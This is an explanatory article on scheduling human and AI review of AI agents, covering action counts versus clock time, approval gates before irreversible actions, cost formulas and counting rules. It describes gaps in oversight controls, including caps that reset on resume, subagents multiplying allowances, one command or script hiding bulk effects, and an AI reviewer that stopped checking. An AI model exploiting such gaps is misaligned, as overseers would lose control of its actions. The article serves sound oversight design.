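# Setting oversight intervals by an agent's actions rather than by elapsed time

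## What an oversight interval is

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. It takes an action, such as running a command, editing a file, searching the web or sending a message, then reads the result and repeats until it finishes or something stops it. An oversight interval is the gap between one review of that work and the next. Time is the most familiar unit, but an interval can also be a number of actions, an amount of computing or money, or a stretch of work that ends when the agent is about to do something hard to undo.

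If a person checks an agent's work every T hours and the agent takes r actions an hour, r × T actions accumulate between checks. With hourly checks and four actions a minute, that is 240 actions. The schedule fixes T but not r. For example, the AI company Anthropic sells a fast mode for some of its Claude models that runs the same model at the same quality up to 2.5 times faster, and users of its coding agent, Claude Code, can turn it on with a single command between instructions. An hourly check would then cover up to 600 actions. At the top speed, the person would have to check every 24 minutes to keep the number at 240.

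In practice the increase would probably be smaller. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Fast mode*, the model generates more tokens (word fragments) per second, but the wait before the first one is no shorter, and a slow test suite takes just as long at either speed. Suppose each action takes 15 seconds, and the model spends 10 of them generating text. Fast mode cuts those 10 seconds to 4, so each action takes 9 seconds and the agent takes 400 actions an hour. Running agents in parallel has a larger effect, since five agents at the ordinary speed take 1,200 actions an hour. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, attributes the difficulty of human oversight to this combination of superhuman speed and scale, including cases where several agents and their subagents interact.

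### The loop and the action

Anthropic describes the loop in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude. The model reads the prompt and requests one or more tool calls. The surrounding software runs them and returns the results, and the model decides what to do next. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call. In the worked example, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they pass.

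For scheduling, an action is one tool call, and "step" means the same thing unless a study defines it differently. The example contains five actions: two test runs, two file reads and an edit. Anthropic counts it as four turns, because a turn is one pass through the loop, and a pass can include several calls or, at the end, none. A cap of two turns would therefore stop the agent just before the edit, while a cap of two actions would stop it after the first file read. A bigger job can chain dozens of calls, and with no cap the loop runs until the agent finishes on its own.

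None of the five actions is a consequential action, meaning one that is hard to undo or affects people or systems outside the task. Emailing a customer would be one, but a plain count of actions gives that email the same weight as reading a file.

### Gates, check-ins and audits

A review is any examination of an agent's work, by a person or by another system. It comes in three forms.

An approval gate stops the agent before an action, which goes ahead only if the reviewer allows it. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a study of diagnosing agent failures and intervening in them live, places a gate before every irreversible action in a simulated back office. The reviewer is another AI model, which sees the task, the agent's instructions and tools, everything the agent has done so far, and the pending action. It can let the action through or, once per run, replace it with another. Letting a mistake through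 and breaking a run that would have succeeded both count against the reviewer.

A check-in is a review of the work an agent has already done, held after a set amount of time or activity. Developers seem to prefer reviewing finished work to watching an agent work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of people who use software agents, participants rarely monitored an agent live and talked most about reviewing its output afterwards. One described reading and approving every line.

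An audit examines a whole system, its records or the organisation that runs it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses "human oversight" only for the period when a system is running and acting in the world, and places audits, design reviews and organisational governance in the wider life of the system. It also describes cumulative failures, which become visible only across many actions taken together. A reviewer at a gate who sees one harmless-looking action at a time could approve every step of such a failure.

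The form of oversight determines what the reviewer can still change. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives two examples. A person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a low-level call, and an agent that asks after an irreversible action has notified the person without giving them any control. By that standard, an hourly check-in on an agent with access to a bank account lets the reviewer correct most of its work but only notifies them of payments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) likewise treats review after the fact as insufficient for irreversible actions, and calls for confirmation prompts before high-impact ones.

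### The four parts of a schedule

The rule "review every 50 actions" sets what to measure (actions) and the limit (50). Together these make up the trigger, the condition that starts a review. The rule doesn't specify what the reviewer sees, what the reviewer may do, or what happens if nobody answers.

Formal treatments can leave these open too. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) divides a task into T stages (T is a count here, not a number of hours) and defines an oversight schedule as the set S of stages s₁ < s₂ < … < s_K at which a person reviews the work, with K smaller than T because nobody can review every stage. Each review costs c(s), and the best schedule makes the total loss

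J(S) = L(S) + c(s₁) + … + c(s_K)

as small as possible, where L(S) is the loss from work that departs from what the person wanted. Since the schedule runs on stages, a faster agent reaches s₁ sooner and the number of stages between reviews stays the same. But the definition has the person turn up at every chosen stage, so the problem of silence never arises.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a handoff to a person is meaningful only if the trigger, the recipient, the evidence and the stopping effect are known. They coded what a reader could reconstruct from 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 documents. The placement of a checkpoint before a consequential action was clearly visible in 6 and partly visible in another 40. One person did the main coding, and the sample is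 not representative. The counts describe what public documents leave out, which may differ from what deployed systems lack.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, describe a review system they added to OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It calls for a review of results after 10 tool calls or 5 minutes of execution. However, the software checks the threshold only when the agent is about to end its response, so an agent that makes 300 calls before reporting gets one such review instead of thirty. The agent also reviews its own results, which can still help. In one of five paired trials, the agent with the review system found that 8 of 80 extra training examples were derived from the validation data, and it dropped a result that the run without it had delivered as an improvement. Five pairs, with a single run on each side, are too few to estimate how often this would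 happen.

| Schedule | Measured quantity | Limit | What the reviewer sees and may do | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate in *ReplayRCA* | Whether the next action is irreversible | Every such action | An AI supervisor sees the history and the pending action; it may allow the action or, once per run, replace it | The prompt permits only "proceed" or "intervene" |
| Review system of Sun and colleagues | Tool calls and minutes of execution | 10 calls or 5 minutes | The agent inspects its own code and records; it may continue, correct the work, ask the user or qualify its conclusion | Work that depends on an open question waits |
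| Caps in the Agent SDK of Anthropic | Turns or dollars | The developer's choice | The developer's program receives the cost, the number of turns and a session ID, and may resume the session | The run has already ended |

In Anthropic's software, a run can exceed even a hard dollar cap because spending is checked only after each model response arrives. The excess can include the cost of that response plus whatever the run's subagents spend before they stop.

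The easiest part for designers to overlook is what an agent should do when its supervisor does not answer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes holding the one action that needs an answer, suspending only the work that depends on its output, and reassessing that work against current data once the answer comes. It warns that a gate which blocks everything becomes a bottleneck, which gives organisations a reason to cut back what they oversee. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that delayed review creates races, so designers have to specify the state in which the agent resumes. For example, an approval that arrives at five o'clock for an edit proposed at two may apply to a file that a colleague has since rewritten. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents that have lost their supervisor altogether shut down automatically after a time limit.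 A limit of 50 actions would not stop an abandoned agent that sits idle with its passwords, because it would never reach the fiftieth action.

### Three kinds of time

In discussions of agents, "hours" can mean how long the agent runs, how long a skilled person would need for the same task, or how long a reviewer takes to respond.

People most often confuse the length of a task in human time with the time an agent spends running. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes "time horizons" for AI models, often in hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. A researcher at METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labour the agent can replace at that success rate. A ten-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model works unattended for ten hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons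 of Frontier AI Models* adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. The human figure therefore doesn't determine an agent's running time or its number of actions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median uninterrupted stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds.

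Running time needs a definition. Sun and colleagues don't count idle time or time spent waiting for the user toward their five minutes. Wall-clock time would include both, so a review could come due when the agent had done nothing.

Response time is the time between a request for review and the answer. If the agent keeps working while it waits D hours, the unseen work grows from r × T to r × (T + D) actions. For the agent above, a 20-minute delay turns 240 unseen actions into 320. If it stops and waits, the figure stays at 240 and the owner loses 80 actions' worth of work. METR's evaluations suggest how much longer human checking can take than the agents' work. About a thousand agent runs should in theory finish in a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. The extra time goes to fixing infrastructure, repairing tasks, and having several people check the runs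 flagged for possible cheating, none of which a faster model would shorten.

### Why people review one another by the calendar

Weekly meetings, quarterly accounts and annual audits fix the time between reviews and let the amount of work vary. This mostly works with people because their rate of work, r, doesn't vary much, so fixing the interval, T, nearly fixes the amount of work done in it, r × T. A bookkeeper who posts 200 entries one week is unlikely to post 2,000 the next, so someone who reviews the books monthly can guess in advance how much work each review will cover.

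Scheduling reviews by the calendar also suits the reviewers, who keep office hours and have other appointments. When a review needs several of them, they all have to be free at the same time. A review due after every 50 actions might fall at three in the morning, or many times in one morning.

Agents weaken the first of these reasons but not the second. An owner can multiply an agent's speed with a command, or start ten more agents, but the reviewer still has the same number of hours in a day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people cannot approve each action in long chains, and calls for human decisions at defined points, set according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

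### The candidate answers

One attractive principle is to trigger reviews by measuring whatever the harm grows with, though this assumes that somebody knows in advance how the harm grows. If each extra edit adds about the same risk, the interval can be a number of edits. If the danger is a drained account, it can be an amount of money. If an agent has left a password exposed, the damage grows by the hour even if the agent does nothing more, so the interval should be a length of time.

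The simplest alternative is to keep time-based intervals and shorten them as agents speed up. Caps on compute or spending are easy to enforce, as the Agent SDK shows. Gates on consequential actions depend on the kind of action, regardless of volume. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) combines checkpoints that a designer specifies for particular actions with requests from the agents, because an agent sometimes needs a person to resolve an ambiguity before it puts a lot of effort into the wrong approach.

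*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on intervals counted in steps. In tests on 300 software-repair tasks, one AI model inspected a coding agent's work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and added advice. Without any monitor, the agent had solved 145 of the tasks. Of the 155 it had failed, it solved about 37 with inspection every 3 steps and about 22 with inspection every 15. On the 145 it had solved, the success rate stayed at 88% or higher at every interval, and sparser inspection used a third fewer tokens. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single interval fits every run. Fixed rules did not solve the problem either. With a monitor that acted only on predefined patterns of behaviour, 35 of 152 failed tasks never triggered a rule, mostly because the agent had reasoned badly while its actions looked normal.

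The proposed interval grows by a fixed number of steps after each inspection that finds the agent on track or only slightly off it, up to a maximum, and returns to its starting value when the monitor makes the agent redo a step. With this rule, one agent solved 76 more of the 300 tasks than it did unmonitored, and a second solved 47 more. Some of the benefit of frequent inspection may come from the monitor tutoring the agent, since the monitor in the fixed-interval experiment was a newer model (GPT-5.2) than the agent (GPT-5-mini). The experiments measure repaired bugs, not harm, so they don't show whether a fixed or changing step count would bring in a reviewer before an agent deleted a customer's data.

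## How the best interval is calculated

Frequent check-ins use up the reviewer's time, and rare ones leave mistakes in place for longer. The best interval minimizes the sum of these two losses.

Suppose a reviewer checks in after every n actions, and each check-in adds a loss of c. Each action has a probability p of introducing an error, which adds a loss of d for every later action until the reviewer finds it. For example, the agent may keep building on a file it has misread. Assume for now that a check-in finds every error made since the last one.

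The review cost per action is c/n. An error can fall anywhere in the interval, so on average about n/2 actions follow it before the next check-in, and it costs about dn/2. Since errors occur at a rate of p per action, the total cost per action is about

c/n + pdn/2

The first term falls as n grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

n* = √(2c/(pd))

In an invented example, a check-in costs $20, one action in a thousand introduces an error (p = 0.001), and an error costs $0.40 per later action. The best interval is then about 316 actions. An agent that takes 100 actions an hour reaches that point in 3.2 hours, and one that takes 1,000 an hour reaches it in 19 minutes.

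| Actions between check-ins | Review cost per action | Error cost per action | Total per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40.0¢ | 1.0¢ | 41.0¢ |
| 100 | 20.0¢ | 2.0¢ | 22.0¢ |
| 316 | 6.3¢ | 6.3¢ | 12.6¢ |
| 1,000 | 2.0¢ | 20.0¢ | 22.0¢ |
| 3,160 | 0.6¢ | 63.2¢ | 63.8¢ |

The bottom row shows the result when an owner sets a 3.2-hour interval for the slower agent and keeps it after the agent becomes ten times faster. The cost per action is then about five times the minimum. Smaller mistakes matter much less, since an interval twice or half as long as the best one adds only 25% to the total cost.

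The square root also makes the interval change more slowly than the error rate. An agent that makes a quarter as many errors needs check-ins half as often. The formula doesn't limit the reviewer's workload, though. If the $20 pays for 20 minutes of someone's time, the faster agent needs slightly more than one full-time reviewer.

### The older formula for computer crashes

Computer operators have long faced a similar problem. A long computation that crashes has to start again, so they save its state from time to time, but each save also takes time. Young showed in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) that the best time between saves is about √(2 × time per save × average time between failures). At one installation Young knew, a save took 15 seconds and failures came 14.72 hours apart on average, so the best interval was 21 minutes. According to *Optimal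 Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used the result for fifty years.

The two formulas match because in both problems the damage averages half an interval of work. A crash destroys the work done since the last save, while an unnoticed error spoils the work done between the error and the next review. But Young assumed that operators notice a failure as soon as it happens, whereas the purpose of a review is to find an agent's errors.

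Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, worked out how far the approximation holds. If a save takes 5 minutes and failures come 24 hours apart on average, Young's formula gives 120 minutes and Daly's more exact one gives 117. If failures come every 15 minutes, the two give about 12 minutes and 9. When failures are this frequent, several can occur in one interval, and more of them occur near its beginning than near its end. A similar effect arises with an agent if a single error ruins the whole run, because a second error then does no further damage. At an interval of 316 actions, the simple formula would overstate the damage from errors by about a tenth.

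Software for testing agents now saves their state on triggers other than elapsed time. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, part of the documentation for the testing tool Inspect, describes options to save after a set number of turns, minutes or tokens. The default is every 500,000 tokens. Inspect waits for the current turn to end before saving, so a ten-minute tool call can delay a save by ten minutes.

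Saving an agent's state does not replace reviewing its work, because the saved state may already contain the error. Restoring a saved state also does not undo the agent's effects on the outside world, such as an email it sent after the save. For this reason, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where agents' errors enter and which controls address them, lists external impact as a separate problem.

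### What a clock costs when the speed varies

If an agent takes a steady 100 actions an hour, an interval of 316 actions is the same as one of 3.2 hours. The choice of unit matters when the agent's speed changes.

The harm from an interval grows with the square of the number of actions in it. Twice as many actions introduce twice as many errors, and each error lasts through twice as many later actions. With a fixed clock, a busy interval therefore adds more harm than a quiet one saves. If m is the average number of actions per interval, the cost per action becomes

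c/m + pdm(1 + CV²)/2

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the agent's rate divided by its mean. This assumes that the rate stays roughly constant between one check-in and the next. The lowest total that a clock can achieve is √(1 + CV²) times the lowest total on an action schedule.

For an agent that spends half its hours at 100 actions an hour and half at 1,900, the mean is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 900, so CV is 0.9 and the error term grows by 81%. The best clock schedule is a check-in about every 14 minutes. It costs 17.0 cents per action, 35% more than the 12.6 cents of the best action schedule. Each check-in covers about 24 actions in a slow hour, which is hardly worth the $20, and about 447 in a fast hour.

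The penalty for using the best clock interval instead of the best action count is small when activity varies by ordinary amounts. The agent described earlier took 240 actions an hour at normal speed and 400 in fast mode. If it spends half its hours in each, the penalty is only 3%. Alternating between one agent and five raises it to 20%. An owner could avoid the penalty by shortening the clock interval whenever the agents speed up, but that amounts to counting actions.

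### Reviewers who miss errors

Now suppose the reviewer catches each error with probability q at each check-in. It takes 1/q check-ins on average to find an error, so the error lasts for half an interval and then another 1/q − 1 full ones, or n(1/q − 1/2) actions in all. The best interval becomes

n* = √(c/(pd(1/q − 1/2)))

When q = 1, this is the same as the earlier formula. When q = 0.5 and the other figures are unchanged, the best interval falls from 316 actions to about 183, and the cost per action rises from 12.6 cents to 21.9 cents.

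The result that a worse reviewer should review more often assumes that each review is a fresh chance to find the error. A reviewer who doesn't know that a tax rule has changed will miss the mistake at every check-in, and the remedy is a different reviewer. Someone who has to review more often may also pay less attention each time, in which case q falls along with n.

AI reviewers can also have an unstable q. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes tests in which a Claude model reviewed AI-written briefs and could look up figures in the companies' statements. In one set of 120 reviews, the prompt truthfully stated how often the drafts contained errors. The model made either no lookups or nine in 96% of the reviews, switching from none to nine somewhere between error rates of 2% and 5%. This was not the best use of effort, since partial checks would have had some value. It also conflicts with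 the formula's assumption that p and q are independent. If an owner tells such a reviewer that the agent has become more reliable, the reviewer could stop checking anything at check-ins. The tests covered only one reviewer model and give no direct evidence about people.

### Harm that grows by the hour

The calculation so far applies to errors that do harm only when the agent acts. A leaked password or a process left running on a rented server keeps doing harm as time passes, even after the agent has stopped, so elapsed time is a better basis for the interval in these cases.

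While the agent keeps working, the clock's advantage is smaller than it looks. Suppose the agent that alternates between 100 and 1,900 actions an hour stays at each speed for days. Checking every 1,000 actions and checking every hour both average one check an hour. Since the agent's actions cause the leaks, 95% of them happen at the fast speed, where checking every 1,000 actions catches them within about half an hour. The average leak lasts half an hour under either schedule, but the longest can last ten hours under the action count and only one under the clock. For a leaked bank account password, the worst case probably matters more than the average.

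A clock schedule is clearly better when the passage of time also causes the errors, for example because a supplier changes the underlying model or a website changes its layout. The calculation is then the same as in the earlier case, except that the length of the interval replaces the number of actions. For the same agent, the best action schedule would cost about 2.3 times as much as the best clock schedule.

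Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, derive a clock of this kind for evaluating an agent that a company has already deployed. Its reliability drifts because of unrecorded changes to its configuration, to the supplier's model and to the people using it. They find that the best number of weeks between evaluations is about

h* = √(2c/(κv))

where c is the cost of an evaluation, v is the variance that drift adds each week, and κ is the cost of being uncertain about the agent's reliability. This form holds when each evaluation samples enough sessions to make measurement error small. They credit the logic to the economics of industrial control charts, which goes back to the 1950s.

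Zhang and Esposito estimated the drift from 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. After about five weeks, uncertainty about the agent's reliability had grown as large as the biggest change they measured around any software release. A result therefore stays informative for about five weeks, but finding the best interval would also require c and κ. The drift estimate is imprecise because it rests on a few sudden changes. In their model, activity still affects the best interval, because κ is proportional to the number of sessions. Doubling the number of interviews per week shortens the interval by about 29%. They also prove that an evaluation has no value, at any interval, if the company can't change its repairs in response to the results.

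### Harm that is complete at once

Some actions, such as wiring money to a fraudster or publishing a customer's medical records, do all their harm the moment the agent takes them. Suppose each such action has probability p of causing a loss D. With check-ins every n actions, the average cost per action is c/n + pD. The harm no longer depends on n, so more frequent check-ins only add to the cost. Check-ins can still stop the agent from repeating a mistake, but they come too late to prevent the first loss.

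An approval gate can prevent that loss. If examining one action costs g and the reviewer catches a bad one with probability q, the gate is worthwhile when g is less than qpD. Suppose examining an action costs $2, one action in a thousand is wrong, and the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones. The gate is worthwhile for actions that could lose more than $4,000. Most payments and nearly all file reads put less than that at risk.

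*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar rule by comparing the expected harm from one unreviewed action with the cost of reviewing it. If errors don't spread, the owner should review every action when the expected harm is greater than the cost, and none when it is smaller. If errors spread through later unreviewed actions, the best policy can be to review only some actions. At the example's rate of spread, the owner should review about a fifth of actions when the expected harm per action is about a third of the review cost, and 92% when it is 80% of the cost. This calculation treats all actions as alike. An owner who can tell payments from file reads would do better to gate the payments and leave the file reads to check-ins.

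| How the harm grows | Example | Suitable schedule |
|---|---|---|
| With each later action | Code built on a wrong assumption | A check-in after a set number of actions |
| With each hour | A leaked password, a process left running | A check-in after a set time |
| All at once | A payment to the wrong person | A gate before the action |

### Whichever comes first

Many agents can do more than one of these kinds of harm, and aircraft maintenance offers a way to combine the schedules. *Aircraft Maintenance*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, lists the units that suit different parts. Fuel pumps run throughout a flight, so mechanics service them by flight hours. Landing gear and the pressurised hull are stressed once per flight, so flight cycles are the better measure. Corrosion continues while an aircraft is parked, so maintenance for it is scheduled by calendar time.

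US rules apply two of these units to the whole aircraft. eCFR's *§ 91.409 Inspections* requires an inspection within the preceding 12 calendar months, and some aircraft also need one every 100 hours (GPO, 2010). For a single part, a maintenance schedule may combine two limits, such as checking a battery every 25 flight hours or every 30 days, whichever comes first.

Which limit comes first depends on how the owner uses the machine. The trade magazine Aircraft Commerce reports that for most groups of maintenance tasks on the Boeing 767, the calendar limit comes before the limits on hours and cycles at typical rates of use. An agent with a limit of 316 actions or 24 hours would usually reach the action limit first. It would reach the 24-hour limit first only if it averaged fewer than about 13 actions an hour, as it might after finishing a job or getting stuck.

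For an agent working at a steady speed, checking in at the earlier of the two limits is close to the best possible schedule. If the owner calculated a separate limit for each kind of harm and each check-in looks for both, the ideal interval is somewhat shorter than the earlier limit, because each check-in prevents two kinds of damage. The gap is largest when the two limits coincide, and even then the simple rule costs only about 6% more than the ideal. Neither limit replaces a gate on payments.

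### Reviewing when something has moved

Actions and hours are both indirect measures of how far the work has gone wrong. A more direct schedule would start a review when some measured quantity moves too far from its intended value. Control engineers call this event-based sampling, as opposed to periodic sampling.

*Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compares two controllers for keeping a randomly varying quantity near zero, in a simple case. The periodic controller measures and corrects the quantity at fixed times. The event-based controller acts only when the quantity has moved a set distance from zero, and immediately returns it to zero. At the same average number of corrections, the variance (the average squared distance from zero) was 4.7 times as large with the periodic controller.

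Part of that gap arose because only the event-based controller could reset the quantity instantly. When both could, periodic control still gave three times the variance of event-based control. Event-based control had a larger advantage in unstable systems, where a deviation tends to grow on its own. *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) also finds an advantage for event-based control in a class of more complicated systems.

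These ratios shouldn't be read as a forecast for agents. The comparison counts corrections but not the effort of watching, so it requires an instrument that measures the right quantity almost continuously with little effort. An owner can measure an agent's spending or the number of records it has deleted this way, but no instrument measures how far the agent has strayed from what its user meant. The pattern rules that Wang and colleagues tested could not measure this either.

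### Where the model fails

Owners rarely know p or d, but moderately wrong estimates are tolerable because the formula takes a square root. Misjudging p by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by a factor of two and raises the cost 25% above the minimum. Misjudging it by a factor of a hundred raises the cost to about five times the minimum. Researchers have measured error rates for some kinds of task, but d is harder to estimate. Most errors probably cost very little and a few cost a great deal, so an average of a few dozen past errors may not include the kind that matters most.

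The model also assumes that each action has an independent chance of error, but errors tend to cluster. Young admitted that computer failures do this, because "you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't." *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes the accumulation of chances of error from contamination, in which an agent keeps and reuses a wrong result, and from cascades, in which one error influences several later steps.

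Clustering by itself doesn't change the best fixed interval, because the average loss is the same whether errors come one at a time or in clusters. But it weakens the case for using a fixed interval at all, because a reviewer who has just found one error has reason to check again sooner than usual.

The formula changes when an error contaminates later work. Suppose the first action after an error costs k, the second 2k, the third 3k and so on, as more of the work depends on the mistake. The harm then grows with the square of the delay, and the best interval is the cube root of 3c/(pk). If k is $0.004, the hundredth action after an error costs $0.40, and the best interval is about 247 actions.

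*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with an extreme form of contamination, in which one wrong step makes every later step wrong. At each check, the user reviews the work so far and, if something is wrong, goes through the steps since the last check to find the first bad one. The agent then redoes everything from that point. Time is the only quantity the model minimizes, and a program works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total.

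In the experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The researchers planted the errors and set the checkpoints using accuracies of 87.5% to 93% per step. Compared with a single check at the end, the calculated checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. Tasks took about 29% less time when the error came early, about 2% less when it came in the middle, and 4.5% more when it came late. Time spent redoing work doesn't measure the cost of a wrong payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying checkpoints that are mandatory for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

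Finally, c may not be constant. If c is a fixed amount plus an amount for each new action, the best interval stays the same, because the second part adds up to the same total under any schedule. The best interval does change if the reviewer has to reread everything from the beginning each time, as with a long document. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* proves, under its assumptions, that the gaps between a fixed number of reviews should then stay the same or grow as the work proceeds. The gaps should be nearly equal when c is close to zero, but all the reviews should come at the very start when c rises steeply enough.

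The accompanying experiments used ten-stage tasks with three reviews each, and AI models played the human reviewer and the judge. On ten web pages, reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 scored 7.74 out of 10 for quality, compared with 7.56 for more evenly spaced reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8, and 4.36 for no review. On 40 literature summaries, the best schedule with growing gaps scored 5.06 and the even one 5.01. These differences between schedules are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The schedules with growing gaps cost less, by a third on the web pages, but there the cost of a review was defined as the number of the stage at which it took place, so earlier reviews necessarily had a lower cost.

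## What to count: actions, compute, money or consequences

The best interval depends on how harm grows, but an owner can only set a limit on something software can measure. The available measures track some kinds of harm much better than others.

| Measure | How software meters it | Harm that a limit catches | Harm that it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Adds one for each call | Loops, and errors that spread through later work | One call with a very large effect |
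| Tokens or compute | Adds up the text the model reads and writes, or processor time | Runaway reasoning and endless retries | A destructive command a few words long |
| Cost of running the agent | Multiplies usage by price | A large bill | Any damage that is cheap to do |
| Money the agent moves | Adds up payments and orders | Drained accounts | Leaks, deletions and false statements |
| Records or systems changed | Compares the state before and after, or counts rows and recipients | Bulk edits and deletions | A small change to something important |
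| Irreversible actions | Classifies each call before it runs | Payments, messages to outsiders, permanent deletions | Reversible errors that spread, and wrongly classified actions |
| Accumulated risk score | Scores each action and combines the scores | Sequences of steps that look harmless one at a time | Risks unlike those in the scorer's training data |

The length of a command has little to do with its effect. An agent can delete a folder of customer records with a few tokens, or spend 100,000 tokens reading a codebase and change nothing. Token limits therefore suit cases where the spending is itself the harm, as when an agent retries the same failing test all night. (Compute can also be a trigger for evaluating a whole model, but there the quantity is the compute that went into training it.)

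A dollar cap shares a weakness with a clock, because the amount of work per dollar varies. If a model's price halves, a $10 cap allows about twice as many actions. The cap may also reset without the owner noticing. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, it covers only the current run, so earlier spending in a resumed session doesn't count toward it. Clearing the conversation also resets the budget. An owner who sets a $5 cap and resumes the session nine times could pay about $50.

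*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats an agent's autonomy as the overlap of separate budgets for money and compute, risk, and human attention. On this view, a cheap run can still be too risky, or it can be safe but take more of a reviewer's time than it is worth.

### Why a raw count of actions misleads

Suppose an owner checks on an agent every 50 actions, and the agent mistakenly starts deleting 1,000 files. If it deletes them one at a time, the owner will check after at most 50 deletions, but a single command that deletes them all counts as one action and finishes before the owner checks. A tight cap on actions may even encourage an agent to do more with each one.

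Scripts can hide still more, because an agent can write a script in one action and run it in another, and that script may send 10,000 emails. A command's wording doesn't reliably show what it will do either. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) points out that a database query beginning with SELECT, the standard command for reading data, isn't necessarily read-only, because it can call other functions.

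Subagents multiply the number of actions allowed if each keeps its own count. A sample specification in *Agent-Native Applications* lets a coordinating agent make 25 tool calls and start up to three subagents, with delegation up to two levels deep. If every agent had the same allowance, the coordinator, its three subagents and their nine subagents could make 325 calls without any agent exceeding its limit. The specification guards against this by limiting the whole application to $1, 180 seconds and 40 calls to the model. Even the limit on model calls doesn't fix the number of actions, since a model can request several tools in one response.

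### Rules for counting

For batch actions, the solution is to count the items an action would change before running it. A database can report how many rows a deletion would match, and software can count a message's recipients before sending it. With a limit of 50 deletions, a command to delete 1,000 files would be stopped before it ran, and an agent deleting them one by one would be stopped after 50.

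A script's effects are harder to count because they may depend on data it reads while running. The owner can run the script on a copy first and count what changes, or count effects where they occur, such as at the mail server or the payment account. A mail server with a limit of 100 messages stops after the hundredth, whether an agent, a subagent or a script sent it. If neither method is available, a cautious owner can assume the script will do the worst thing its permissions allow. Waghmare and Sufi similarly classify a call by its most serious effect and treat an unrecognised call as irreversible.

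Subagents should draw on one shared allowance. In *Agent-Native Applications*, tool calls pass through a common software layer that can track how much of a budget remains, and a separate checker prevents the coordinating agent from raising its own limits. This works only if the agents have no other route to their tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that the platform itself limit the number of subagents, their request rate and their resource use, so that the limits still apply if subagents keep running after someone stops the coordinating agent. When the work spans several organisations, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping oversight coherent.

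A count should also survive a restart, and only a review should return it to zero.

These rules make the count a better measure of how much has changed, but not of how important the changes are. For example, altering one line in a payroll formula still counts as one change, even if it affects every employee's pay.

### An example with 10,000 actions

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions would take 80 irreversible ones. Requiring approval before each of those would produce 80 prompts, while a check-in every 50 actions would require 200 reviews, all after the actions had been taken.

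The gate stops the agent less than half as often as the check-ins do, and each prompt covers one action instead of 50. If the irreversible actions are scattered at random, about 134 of the 200 check-ins cover none of them. At the other 66, the reviewer learns of a payment or an email about 25 actions after it was sent, on average, which is too late to stop it.

However, the 80 prompts leave 9,920 actions unreviewed. If one action in a thousand introduces an error, about ten of them will do so, and the gate does not stop those errors from spreading. Adding a check-in every 316 actions, the best interval in the earlier example, brings the total to about 112 stops. That is still fewer than 200, and the reviewer sees every irreversible action before it happens.

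### The cost of a wrong label

The figure of 80 depends on software labeling every action correctly. If the software labels an irreversible action as reversible, no prompt appears, and the owner finds out at the next check-in or not at all.

This mistake usually costs much more than an unnecessary prompt. With the figures from the earlier gate example, a prompt costs $2 and prevents 0.05% of the possible loss on average, or $50 if a wrong action would lose $100,000. Leaving it out costs the owner $48 on balance, while an unnecessary prompt wastes $2. If u is the probability that an action is irreversible, asking is worthwhile when

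u > g/(qpD)

This rule adds u to the earlier rule for gates. As before, g is the cost of examining the action, and qpD is the average loss that a prompt prevents. The threshold here is 4%, so the owner should ask even when the action is probably reversible. With $10,000 at stake, the threshold rises to 40%.

Waghmare and Sufi's work suggests that wrong labels are common. They define five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover, and irreversible. Compensable means that a further step, such as a refund, reaches an acceptable result at a known cost. They rate 115 of the 536 tools in their registry (21.5%) as irreversible. This is compatible with the 0.8% figure, which measures how often agents take irreversible actions, not how many tools could perform them.

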